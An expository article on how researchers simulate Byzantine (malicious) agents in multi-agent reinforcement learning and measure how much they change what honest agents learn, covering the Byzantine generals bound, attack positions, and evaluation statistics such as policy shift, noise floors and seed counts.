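# Simulating Byzantine Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: How Much a Malicious Minority Changes What the Others Learn

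## What a Byzantine agent is, and where it can sit in a learning system

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, usually small neural networks, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Most methods assume that every agent behaves as intended. A Byzantine agent may act or send messages arbitrarily, through malfunction or malice, and the others do not know which agent it is. An honest agent follows the intended learning rule and pursues the intended goal. Since about 2017, researchers have studied how much a malicious minority changes what the others learn by simulating many honest agents with and without one or a few Byzantine agents and comparing the results. The effect depends a good deal on where in the learning system the malicious agent sits and on whether the honest agents are still learning when they meet it.

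### The Byzantine generals problem

The name comes from the study of unreliable computers. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), asked how a group of processors can agree on a value when some of them are faulty. Until then, Lamport recalls, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. They cannot, if the faulty processor sends different things to the other two. Two years later Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story, because Lamport had noticed how much attention a problem gets when it comes with one. (His generals were Albanian at first, until a colleague reminded him that some Albanians live outside Albania.)

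In the story, several divisions of an army surround a city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals are traitors. The loyal ones follow an agreed procedure, but the traitors may do anything. Engineers call this kind of behavior in a computer arbitrary failure. Unlike a crashed computer, which only stops responding, one that fails arbitrarily may send false messages, send different false messages to different recipients, coordinate with other faulty machines, or work correctly until the worst possible moment.

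Lamport and his co-authors reduce the problem to a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With three generals and one traitor, no procedure can guarantee both conditions. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander issued two different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. If the commander did tell Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat for the same reason. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

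The general bound follows from this small case. If a procedure let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could solve the three-general problem by each simulating f of them, which is impossible. Coping with f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 participants, and Lamport and colleagues give a procedure that works with that number. With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant passes on the order he received and then takes the majority of the three values he holds. These results assume unsigned messages. When nobody can forge a signature, a commander who signs two different orders can be caught, and agreement is possible with any number of traitors.

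The theorem is about agreement, so it does not show that a learning team is safe whenever fewer than a third of its members are malicious. Honest agents can agree on a bad estimate. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from pushing the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they declined to define a bad plan. They remark that if an input device supplies meaningless values, their solution guarantees only that all processors use the same value. The bound marks where agreement becomes impossible, whereas damage to a learned policy is a matter of degree. The theorem also does not cover a saboteur who sends no messages and blocks a doorway.

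Even for agreement, the figure of one third no longer holds when agents exchange long lists of numbers, as learning agents do, instead of a single order. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, cite a result on agents that try to learn the average of vectors they hold. To remove the Byzantine influence entirely, the number of reliable agents has to grow with the number of Byzantine agents multiplied by the length of the vectors. A neural network may have many thousands of parameters, so no realistic team has enough reliable agents, and the practical question is how much influence remains.

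### Learning from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state, such as the position and health of every unit in a battle game. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from its observations. In current work it is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its policy.

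Learning changes the parameters of the policy, that is, the weights of the network. The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, and Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes its update as

ψ ← ψ + α γᵗ G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here ψ stands for the parameters, α is the learning rate (a small positive number), t is the step number, and G is the return from that step onwards. Moving the parameters in the direction of the last term, ∇ log π(a | s), makes action a more likely in state s. The method thus makes an action more likely if a positive return followed it and less likely if a negative one did. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a single update.

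As a toy example, suppose an agent has two actions, helping and waiting, and one parameter, the log-odds of helping. It starts at even odds with a learning rate of 0.1. If it helps at the first step and the return is +1, its probability of helping rises from 50% to about 51.2%. If it helps and the return is −1, the probability falls to about 48.8%. The formula does not account for why the return was low, so an agent that did the right thing next to a saboteur gets the same update as one that made a mistake, and these updates add up over thousands of episodes.

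Returns vary widely between episodes, so most methods subtract an estimated value from G to steady the update. Amato notes that this subtraction does not change the average direction of learning, provided the estimate does not depend on the action. Actor-critic methods, in which the policy is called the actor, go further and replace the part of the return that has not yet arrived with an estimate from a second learner, the critic. A false value estimate can then push the policy in the wrong direction even when every reward is genuine, which gives a Byzantine agent a second way to interfere with learning.

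### Teams with a shared reward

In a cooperative team, all agents receive the same reward. The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to another given the agents' combined actions, one reward function, and a set of observations for each agent. Because no agent sees the whole state, each one chooses its actions based on its past observations and actions.

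When the agents share a reward, G in the update formula is the return of the whole team, which depends on the joint actions of all the agents. A malicious agent's actions therefore affect the update of every honest agent, even if they never exchange a message.

Teams can train in several ways. In fully decentralised training, each agent learns separately from its own history and the shared reward. A central controller can instead choose everyone's actions, but this soon becomes unwieldy because the number of combined actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Amato describes the most common arrangement as a compromise between the two, called centralised training for decentralised execution. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), for example, the learning algorithm can use all agents' histories and the true state of the game, while each finished policy can use only its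 own agent's history. Agents of the same kind often share one network, so each agent's experience updates the policy they all use. In networked learning, agents have no central trainer and pass estimates to their neighbours.

Three algorithms recur in the experiments:

- QMIX lets each agent learn values for its own actions and combines them into a team value that never falls when an individual value rises, so that each agent's favourite action is also its part of the team's favourite combination.
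- MADDPG trains continuous-action policies with critics that see the observations and actions of all agents. Amato writes that it is no longer in wide use, but several older attack and defence papers build on it.
- MAPPO also uses a central critic and clips each update, which limits how far the policy moves at once. Clipping softens the effect of one corrupted batch of experience, though many small pushes in the same direction can still add up.

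The decentralised methods in Amato's survey assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same data. A Byzantine agent breaks this assumption. Methods that were guaranteed to converge then lose that guarantee, though they may still work well in some settings. Theory therefore leaves open whether one deviating agent ruins the others' learning or hardly disturbs it, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

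### The recurring test worlds

Four families of simulated worlds appear again and again.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, consists of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each allied unit has its own agent with a limited field of view, and the game's built-in AI commands the enemy. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) uses that AI at difficulty level 7. The enemy army counts as part of the environment, so a Byzantine agent in SMAC controls one of the allied units. A later version, SMACv2, adds randomness and hides more of the battlefield.

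In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect food. Each agent and food item has a level. A group can pick up an item only if the members' levels add up to at least the item's level, and the team earns a positive reward only when it does (*Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

The multi-agent particle environments are two-dimensional worlds with simple physics, in which agents move among landmarks. The tasks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) include Spread, Predator-Prey and Speaker-Listener, which also requires communication.

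Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator among several agents. In *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (2026), four agents control the ankles of an Ant robot, so a single malicious agent would control part of the body that the others are trying to walk with.

The malicious share is the number of Byzantine agents divided by the number of all agents. In a team of four, such as the Ant, the smallest nonzero share is 25%, so a result from such a team is weak evidence about the effect of one bad agent in a hundred.

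It is risky to measure the damage from an attack by comparing a clean result in one paper with a result under attack in another. Amato cites a meta-analysis of 75 papers on cooperative learning by Gorsane and colleagues, who found that most papers evaluate on a single environment and a third report no measure of uncertainty. They also found that results for the same algorithm on the same SMAC maps differ substantially between papers.

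### Four places for a Byzantine agent

Figura and colleagues define a Byzantine agent as one that sends arbitrary, and generally different, information to each of its neighbours and also follows an arbitrary policy. This definition combines the inconsistent messages of the two-faced general with the power to act in the world. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on actions, and counts both the random behaviour of a broken robot and the deliberate harm done by a hijacked one as Byzantine.

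A proof can cover arbitrary behaviour by a Byzantine agent, but a simulation measures only the damage from the behaviour its designer chooses, such as random actions, a reversed reward, or a policy trained to do harm. A more damaging behaviour may exist. Random actions, for example, are a weak test of whether a team can withstand a Byzantine agent.

First, a Byzantine agent can be a worker that supplies experience to one shared policy. Many copies of the game run in parallel, each worker reports what it experienced or how it would change the policy, and a central learner combines the reports. Suppose nine honest workers propose changing a parameter by +1 and one Byzantine worker proposes −10. The average is −0.1, so the shared policy moves in the wrong direction. This can happen even if the workers never play in the same game.

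A Byzantine agent that exchanges value estimates with its peers harms them through the critic. In consensus learning, each agent receives a private reward, estimates how well the whole team is doing, and averages that estimate with those of its neighbours. Figura and colleagues report from their earlier work that a single self-interested agent can lead all the others to learn policies that serve its goal, however poor those policies are for the team. An honest agent cannot see the others' rewards, so it has little to check their estimates against.

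A Byzantine agent can also be a teammate that acts in the same world. Li and colleagues let an attacker choose one agent at the start of an episode and replace that agent's actions with its own. The other agents do not know which one it controls. In Level-Based Foraging, one of their test worlds, suppose a food item has level 3 and the only two agents have levels 1 and 2. Both are needed to collect it, so either can stop the team by walking away. A teammate can do more harm when the task depends more on that teammate, so walking away does little damage where each agent can collect most of the food alone.

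The last position a Byzantine agent can occupy is that of message sender. In Speaker-Listener, the speaker knows which landmark is the target but cannot move, and the listener can move but does not know the target. A Byzantine speaker only has to name the wrong landmark to mislead the listener. The listener may then go to the wrong place even with a flawless policy, because the false message is part of its observation.

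One agent can be in several of these places at once. In Figura and colleagues' work, the Byzantine agents send false parameters and also act in the shared world. A defence that filters the parameters does not address the agents' actions.

### Attacks during training and attacks during execution

In a training-time attack, the Byzantine agent is present while the honest agents learn. It can influence them through a false report, a false value estimate, a corrupted team return or a misleading message. In each case, the influence enters the parameters ψ through the update formula and can remain there after the attacker has gone.

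Only a training-time attack can change what honest agents learn. In an execution-time attack, the honest agents have finished learning and their policies are frozen, so ψ is the same before and after the attack. The attacker can still lead them into situations they rarely met in training, where they choose badly and the return may collapse. But if the experimenter removes the attacker and starts a new episode, the honest agents behave as they did before.

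Frozen policies also simplify the attacker's task. Li and colleagues observe that agents with frozen policies are part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. They use this to prove that a most harmful adversary always exists against a frozen team. When the honest agents are still learning, the attacker's problem keeps changing, because they adjust to the attacker while it adjusts to them.

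Where a Byzantine agent can sit depends on when it attacks. A worker that supplies experience or a peer that exchanges value estimates has a role only during learning. A teammate or a sender of messages can attack during learning or afterwards, and a single paper may contain both cases. Li and colleagues train their honest agents with adversaries present, then freeze the policies for the final attack. Even with frozen policies, the agents respond to a suspicious teammate within an episode, because each policy takes into account the episode's history and a running estimate of who is hostile. They learned this response during training.

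Byzantine agents can change an honest agent's policy without damaging it. Figura and colleagues stress that their honest agents look for the best policy in a world that contains the Byzantine agents, which may differ from the best policy in a world without them. For example, a forager whose partner never helps lift heavy food reasonably learns to ignore it. The forager will keep ignoring heavy food after a reliable partner takes over, at least until further training changes its policy.

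## How a damaged run is compared with a clean one

Suppose a team of four agents trains twice, once with only honest agents and once with a saboteur among them, and the second team earns a lower return. The saboteur did not do its share of the work, and it may also have got in the others' way or changed what they learned. Chance plays a part too, since even two clean runs rarely end with the same return. Comparing the two teams' returns can't separate these causes, so researchers need further measurements.

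### Measures of lost return

The simplest measure is the raw loss,

L = J_clean − J_attacked

where J is the average return over many episodes. The loss is in the units of the game, so a loss of 12 may be trivial in one game and total in another. To compare tasks, researchers rescale the returns. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe the usual practice for Atari games, where a random agent scores 0, an average human scores 1, and every other score lies on the line through those two points. For an attack, the clean run is the natural upper reference point:

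D = (J_clean − J_attacked) / (J_clean − J_random)

In an invented example, the clean team gets a return of 20, a team acting at random gets 2, and the attacked team gets 8, so D is 12/18, or 67%. When D is 100%, the attacked team does no better than random play, and a capable attacker can make it do worse. Dividing the loss of 12 by the clean return alone would give 60%, but that method makes no sense in games where returns are negative.

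*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) rescales returns differently, between the lowest and highest return that any algorithm in the comparison achieves on the task. This works for ranking algorithms, but a measure of damage calculated this way can change when someone adds another algorithm to the comparison.

Under their protocol, researchers report the return together with a measure specific to the environment, such as the win rate (the fraction of battles won). The two can change separately. For example, a team that used to win with three survivors and now wins with one still has the same win rate. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best algorithms won close to 100% of battles on most of the 14 most popular SMAC maps, so an attack there may do a good deal of harm before it lowers the win rate. On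 a map that the clean team wins narrowly, a small disturbance can turn many wins into losses.

When the attacker is present during training, the final return leaves out how the team got there. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the performance of a run as the average return over all K of its training episodes,

A = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K) / K

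which is the area under the learning curve divided by the number of episodes. A related measure is T(c), the number of training steps a run needs before its return reaches a chosen threshold c. An attack that merely delays learning lowers A and raises T(c), but may leave the final return where it was.

A run that never reaches the threshold has no T(c), and leaving such runs out makes an attack look milder than it is. T(c) therefore belongs next to the share of runs that never converge:

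F(c) = (runs that end below c) / (all runs)

The share of runs that fail can matter more than the average return. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO extends, 100 times on the task of swinging up a pendulum. About 30% of the runs failed, and their returns fell outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean. If the average return falls from 20 to 14 under attack, it could mean that every run lost 6 points, or that three runs in ten collapsed to zero while the other seven learned as well as before.

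Researchers also have to decide which version of the policy to evaluate. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the best joint policy found at any point in training, tested on 320 episodes. In an attacked run, that policy may come from before the attack took effect, so the results would not show a late collapse. On one Atari benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues compared final scores with scores based on a maximum and found that the choice between them mattered more than the actual difference between the algorithms. The final policy is the safer choice for attack experiments, but whichever policy is used, the clean and attacked runs must follow the same rule.

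### Whose reward counts

In consensus learning each agent has a private reward, so anyone comparing runs has to decide whether to include the attacker's reward in the team average. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) put five agents on a six-by-six grid. Each agent has its own target cell and loses points for its distance from it and for collisions. The honest agents try to maximise the average reward of all five, including the attacker, while the attacker maximises only its own. Separate reward curves for each agent show that after training the attacker performed nearly optimally and the other four did badly. In an average over all five, the attacker's success offsets part of the others' loss.

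The team average can understate or even hide the harm to honest agents. Suppose each of five agents earns −10 in the clean run. Under attack, the attacker still earns −10 and the four honest agents fall to −30. Each honest agent has lost 20 points, but the team average has dropped by only 16, from −10 to −26. If the attacker had a private source of reward and earned +80, the team average would rise to −8, and the attack would look like an improvement. This is plausible because Figura and colleagues allow the attacker to alter its own reward.

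The better measure is the average return of the honest agents only, taken over the same positions in both runs. If the attacker has replaced agent 1, the clean average should leave out agent 1 too. Otherwise a difference in difficulty between positions counts as damage.

When all agents share a single reward, the attacker has no separate reward to exclude from the comparison. The shared return still depends on the work the attacker has stopped doing, and separating the effect of that lost work from deliberate harm requires a control experiment.

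### Policy shift

A lower return does not prove that the honest agents have learned anything different, and an unchanged return does not prove that they have learned the same thing. To look at the learning itself, a researcher can compare the action probabilities of the two policies in the same state. One measure is the total variation distance:

TV(s) = ½ Σₐ |π_clean(a | s) − π_attacked(a | s)|

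It is 0 when the policies agree exactly and 1 when they have no action in common. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(s) = Σₐ π_clean(a | s) log [π_clean(a | s) / π_attacked(a | s)]

Suppose the clean policy helps a teammate with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2, while the attacked policy helps with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. The total variation distance is 0.2, so the attack has moved a fifth of the probability from helping to waiting. The KL divergence of the clean policy from the attacked one is about 0.09 with natural logarithms, and about 0.10 with the two policies swapped. The first of these becomes infinite if the attacked policy never takes an action that the clean policy sometimes takes. Total variation is easier to interpret for these reasons.

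*General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) adds up the absolute differences in probability over every cell of a small grid, which is total variation without the factor of one half or the averaging. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling* (2021) replaces KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move, so two nearly equal forces count as close.

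The policy shift is the average of TV(s) or KL(s) over a fixed set of states. States taken only from the clean run omit situations that only an attacker causes. If each policy is evaluated on states from its own run, the result mixes a change in the policy with a change in the states it encounters. A reasonable compromise is to pool equal numbers of states from both runs and evaluate both policies on that pool. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise restricts the comparison to observations that occur in the actual task, because these may be only a small part of all possible observations. If agents have memory, the pool must contain whole histories.

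In an execution-time attack, the policy shift is zero by construction. The 2020 work on visited states measures the change in behaviour instead, as the difference in the share of time each agent spends in each cell.

### Two clean runs may already disagree

Many cooperative tasks have several equally good solutions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without talking, and earn 1 point if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Two agents that train together soon settle on a lever, and it does not matter which.

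If one clean run settles on lever 3 and another on lever 7, both earn the full point, but the total variation distance between their policies is 1, the maximum. If every lever is equally likely, two clean runs agree one time in ten, so their average distance is 0.9. A distance of 0.9 between one clean run and one attacked run is therefore not evidence that the attack changed what the agents learned.

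The same happens in more complex games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, agents can learn that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card" (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023). *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes one trained agent that signals a playable card by its rank and another that mostly uses colour.

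The distance between clean runs is thus the noise floor for policy shift, and only the excess over it is evidence of an attack:

excess shift = (average distance between clean and attacked runs) − (average distance between pairs of clean runs)

In the lever game the excess is at most 0.1, so the measure is almost useless there. It is more informative in tasks with one clearly best way to play. The training method also affects how informative it is. Hu and colleagues train agents with partners whose lever labels are randomly shuffled, so the agents gain nothing from an arbitrary convention. When one lever is worth 0.9 points and the others are worth 1, separately trained agents all choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart. They score a tenth of a point below the maximum, but their noise floor drops to nearly zero.

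Cross-play gives a second view of the same problem. The experimenter takes one agent from each of two runs and lets them play together. For a game with two players, the cross-play score is

XP(1, 2) = ½ [J(first agent of run 1 with second agent of run 2) + J(first agent of run 2 with second agent of run 1)]

A cross-play score well below what each team earns by itself means that the runs have learned incompatible habits. Cross-play also needs a baseline for the normal variation between runs, which is the score when two clean runs are paired.

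Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices, gives the whole noise floor. They trained 22 variants of one algorithm, with eight seeds each, on a cooperative game called Yokai. Average cross-play was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants, so implementation details added nothing measurable to the effect of the seed. But they had first discarded 11 of the 22 variants because those teams did not play well enough even with their own training partners. Implementation details mattered little to compatibility among the teams that learned the game, but they apparently decided whether a team learned it at all, so a clean run from someone else's code is still a poor reference for damage.

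### The two-by-two test

To separate what an attacker does during an episode from what it leaves behind, an experimenter can train teams clean and under attack, freeze both, and evaluate each with the attacker absent and present. With invented average returns, the results might look like this:

| | Attacker absent during evaluation | Attacker present during evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Team trained clean | 20 | 8 |
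| Team trained under attack | 17 | 14 |

The team trained without the attacker earns a return of 20, which drops to 8 when the attacker is added. This loss of 12 is the immediate disruption and involves no learning by the honest agents. The team trained with the attacker earns 17 when the attacker is removed, 3 less than the clean-trained team, and this difference measures the lasting change in the learned policy. When the attacker is present, the team trained with it earns 14 and the clean-trained team earns 8, so adapting to the attacker during training raised the return by 6.

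Many training-time experiments compare only the 20 with the 14. The difference of 6 correctly measures how much worse the team does when an attacker is present from start to finish. It is a poor measure of the effect on learning, because it combines the 3 points of lasting change (20 − 17) with the 3 points that the adapted team still loses when the attacker is present (17 − 14). Experiments on frozen teams measure only the top row, so they can show a loss of 12 without providing any information about how a malicious agent would have changed what the others learned.

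Li and colleagues come close to filling all four cells. They test ordinary MAPPO and a version trained with adversaries, each with and without an attack. But they train a new attacker against each frozen team, so the two cells in the right-hand column involve different attackers. This is a fair test of a defence, since a real attacker would also adjust. Measuring adaptation to one particular attacker would require using the same attacker in both cells.

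"Attacker absent" also needs a definition. If an honest agent from a clean run takes the attacker's place, it may follow a different convention from its new teammates, and the resulting misunderstandings would count as lasting damage. If moving an agent from one clean team to another lowers the return from 20 to 18, for instance, then 2 of the 3 points in the example may be ordinary miscoordination. Teams whose members share one network avoid this problem because another copy of the network can take the place. The experimenter can also leave the place empty for both teams, if the task still works with one agent fewer.

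"Lasting" here means only that the change remains in the frozen policy. Some of the large comparative tests examine whether the change disappears with further clean training.

In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) make a general case for experiments of this kind. They surveyed papers from one major conference and found that 91% of the empirical ones ranked algorithms by performance, whereas about 35% contained a controlled experiment meant to explain how an algorithm works. They argue that ranking algorithms shows which ones worked but doesn't explain why. Two attacks that both reduce the return to 14 would tie in a ranking, even if one had left the honest agents' policies unchanged.

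### Choosing what to put in the attacker's place

A hijacked agent stops helping, and it may also do harm. The absent-agent baseline, in which the agent is missing or idle, measures only the loss of help. Suppose the clean-trained team from the table earns 13 when one member stands still. Of the 12 points of immediate disruption, 7 come from losing a helper and 5 from the attacker's actions.

The choice of clean run can considerably change how a result is interpreted. Li and colleagues run their StarCraft tests on a map where four allied units face three enemies. They note that hijacking one ally makes the battle in effect three against three. The honest agents lose their numerical advantage even if the attacker does nothing clever, so the fair comparison is with a clean run of three honest agents against three enemies.

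An idle agent can still affect the team, as when an idle soldier draws enemy fire or an idle robot blocks a doorway. Removing the agent changes what the others observe, and may produce observations that never occurred in training. A third baseline is a team trained with three members from the beginning, which shows how well three agents could do if they had never relied on a fourth. Careful researchers state which of these baselines they use.

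An agent that picks its actions at random simulates broken hardware. If it does more damage than an idle agent, activity itself is harmful in that task. A scripted agent follows a fixed rule, such as always walking away from the food. Anyone can reproduce it exactly and use it unchanged in every cell of the two-by-two test, but the damage it can do is limited by what its designer thinks of. A trained attacker learns by reinforcement learning to lower the honest agents' return, and may find tricks that no designer thought of. Li and colleagues also use transferred attackers, which train against one algorithm and then attack a team that uses another, to represent an adversary without access to the team it wants to harm.

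Even a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Write J(π, μ) for the return of a frozen honest team π that faces an attacker with policy μ. The worst-case damage is

W(π) = J_clean − min over all μ of J(π, μ)

Li and colleagues prove that a most harmful attacker exists against any frozen team. But training produces one policy, μ′, and J(π, μ′) cannot be lower than the minimum over all policies. The damage done by μ′ is therefore at most W(π), apart from sampling error. Reinforcement learning can stop at a mediocre strategy for the attacker, and the experiment does not show how far the damage falls below W(π).

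A weak attacker is most misleading when it is used to test a defence. Suppose a trained attacker lowers an ordinary team's score by 12 points and a defended team's by 4. The defence may have removed most of the danger, or it may have made the game harder for the attacker to learn, while a better attack would still lower the score by 12. It helps to train several attackers from different seeds, for longer than seems necessary, and to report the most damaging one on fresh episodes, because picking and scoring it on the same episodes exaggerates the damage. A quick check is to compare the trained attacker with random and transferred agents; if either does more harm, the training has failed.

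### Malicious share and effective share

The malicious share does not take into account how often the Byzantine agents misbehave. The effective share does:

effective share = (Byzantine agents / all agents) × (fraction of their actions or messages that is corrupted)

One hijacked agent in a team of five makes the malicious share 20%. If the attacker controls that agent in only one step out of ten, the effective share is 2%, the same as if one agent in fifty misbehaved all the time. Likewise, an attacker that replaces one of four agents in half of the training episodes has an effective share of 12.5%.

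The effective share makes budgets comparable, but it does not predict damage because it does not account for when the corrupted steps occur or how many others depend on the malicious agent. A corrupted step in the middle of a battle matters more than one after the battle is won, and an attacker that can choose when to act will act during the battle. If the malicious agent in a team of ten carries the only key, the team can lose its entire return even though the malicious share is 10%.

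### Attacking each member in turn

Team members are rarely interchangeable, so the damage depends on which one the attacker controls. Li and colleagues train each team with five seeds and then attack each of its N members separately, which makes 5 × N attacks per environment. Their StarCraft and foraging tasks have four agents each, so there are 20 attacks in each task.

An experimenter can report the average or the maximum damage across members, depending on the kind of failure being studied. Suppose that hijacking each of the four members in turn lowers the team's score by 2, 3, 3 and 16 points. An experimenter who attacked only the first would report a loss of 2. The average of 6 is the expected damage if a random member breaks down, and the maximum of 16 is the damage from an adversary that knows which member to attack.

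The 20 attacks involve only five independently trained teams. If one team happened to learn a fragile strategy, all four attacks on it will look unusually damaging, so a confidence interval that treated the 20 results as independent would be too narrow. A thousand evaluation episodes with one trained team likewise provide a lot of information about that team but very little about what another training run would produce.

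### How many runs are enough

Training takes a lot of computation, and Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs per task were the norm in deep reinforcement learning. To test how reliable so few runs are, they trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drew small samples from the results. They needed roughly 50 to 100 runs to reduce the uncertainty in the median score to an acceptable level. Even with 100 runs, an algorithm could appear to differ by 20% from itself when they compared different sets of its runs. An attack experiment with three clean and three attacked runs could easily show a loss of that size when the attack had no effect.

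They advise reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and pooling tasks to get more out of the available runs. A stratified bootstrap redraws each task's runs at random with replacement, recalculates the overall score, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the confidence interval. They found that this worked well with 10 runs per task, but that the interval was too narrow with 3. When the intervals of two conditions overlap, the right procedure is to calculate an interval for the difference between the conditions, which is the quantity of interest for an attack anyway.

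Jordan and colleagues, however, found that bootstrap intervals became reliable only at between 10 and 100 seeds, depending on how the tasks were weighted. Their reference was about 334,000 executions for each pair of algorithm and environment. The two studies summarise performance differently, and Agarwal and colleagues pool scores from 26 games, whereas most attack experiments cover only a handful of tasks. For those experiments, 10 runs may not always be enough.

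Extra seeds help more on some tasks than on others. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, the average confidence interval shrank from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. At ten seeds it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and still 30% on the hardest.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of all scores and averages the rest, so that a few freak results do not distort it. This measure needs caution here because an attack may do its damage by making a few runs collapse. If an attack ruins two runs out of ten on a task and leaves the others alone, the interquartile mean discards both and shows no damage. Jordan and colleagues use the ordinary mean partly because it includes the bad runs. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the fraction of runs that exceed each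 possible score, which keeps the collapsed runs visible.

Tanaka and Mahmood add that a confidence interval does not measure how much runs vary, because it shrinks as the number of runs grows, while the spread between runs does not. They suggest reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range. An attack that doubles this distance without changing the average does a kind of damage, because it makes the outcome of training less predictable. With only ten runs, these percentiles are little more than the best and worst results, so the suggestion best suits simulations that take little compute and can be run many times.

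For cooperative multi-agent learning, Gorsane and colleagues propose a protocol with defaults of 10 training runs per task and 32 evaluation episodes every 10,000 steps. They also ask researchers to report results for every task, since a subset can mislead. In the original SMAC data, QMIX clearly beats an older method called VDN across 14 maps, but Gorsane and colleagues could make the difference disappear by picking six of those maps with a typical mix of easy and hard ones. Similarly, an author who tries an attack on many maps and reports only the ones where it worked can make the attack look impressive.

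When runs are compared in pairs, as in cross-play or the noise floor, one odd run can affect several comparisons. Eight clean runs form 28 pairs, for example, and each run appears in seven of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each run in only one pair within a variant when they calculate confidence intervals.

Researchers can also save runs by giving the clean and the attacked run the same seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out the gain for any two conditions. With n pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated difference is

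(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations in the two conditions and ρ is the correlation between runs that share a seed. If both standard deviations are 5 and there are ten pairs, a 95% interval extends nearly 5 points either side of the estimate when ρ is 0, and less than 2 points when ρ is 0.9. The lasting change of 3 points in the two-by-two example would be lost in the noise in one case and clear in the other.

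Sharma's evidence comes from a simulated economy of 100 households, in which a learned tax policy either did or did not include a basic income. The correlations over 22 seeds lay between 0.68 and 0.99. An attack may well break this correlation, because a saboteur that acts from the first episode changes the whole run, and the shared seed may eventually have very little effect. Agarwal and colleagues also note that a fixed seed does not control all randomness on graphics processors. Pairing is still worth trying because it does almost no harm if the correlation is zero, but an experimenter should report the correlation rather than assume it.

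Agarwal and colleagues also advise against sorting results into significant and not significant. This matters a good deal when the malicious share is small, because the expected effect is small too. Suppose one Byzantine agent in fifty lowers the return from 20 to 19, with a 95% interval for the loss that runs from −3 to 5. The result is not significant, but it does not show that the agent is harmless, because the interval is also compatible with a loss of a quarter of the return.

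## Faulty workers that feed one shared policy, 2017 to 2025

Workers that feed a shared policy usually act in separate copies of the task, so a Byzantine worker can do harm only through what it reports to the central server that updates the policy. This makes the damage easier to interpret than in a team that shares an environment. The attacker is absent when the finished policy is tested on its own, so any remaining loss of return reflects a lasting change in the policy.

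### Averages, medians and Krum

The problem first came up outside reinforcement learning. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, studied the usual way of training a neural network on many machines. In each round, every worker estimates the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move, from its own share of the data. The server averages the estimates and updates the parameters. They proved that a single Byzantine worker can make this average equal any vector.

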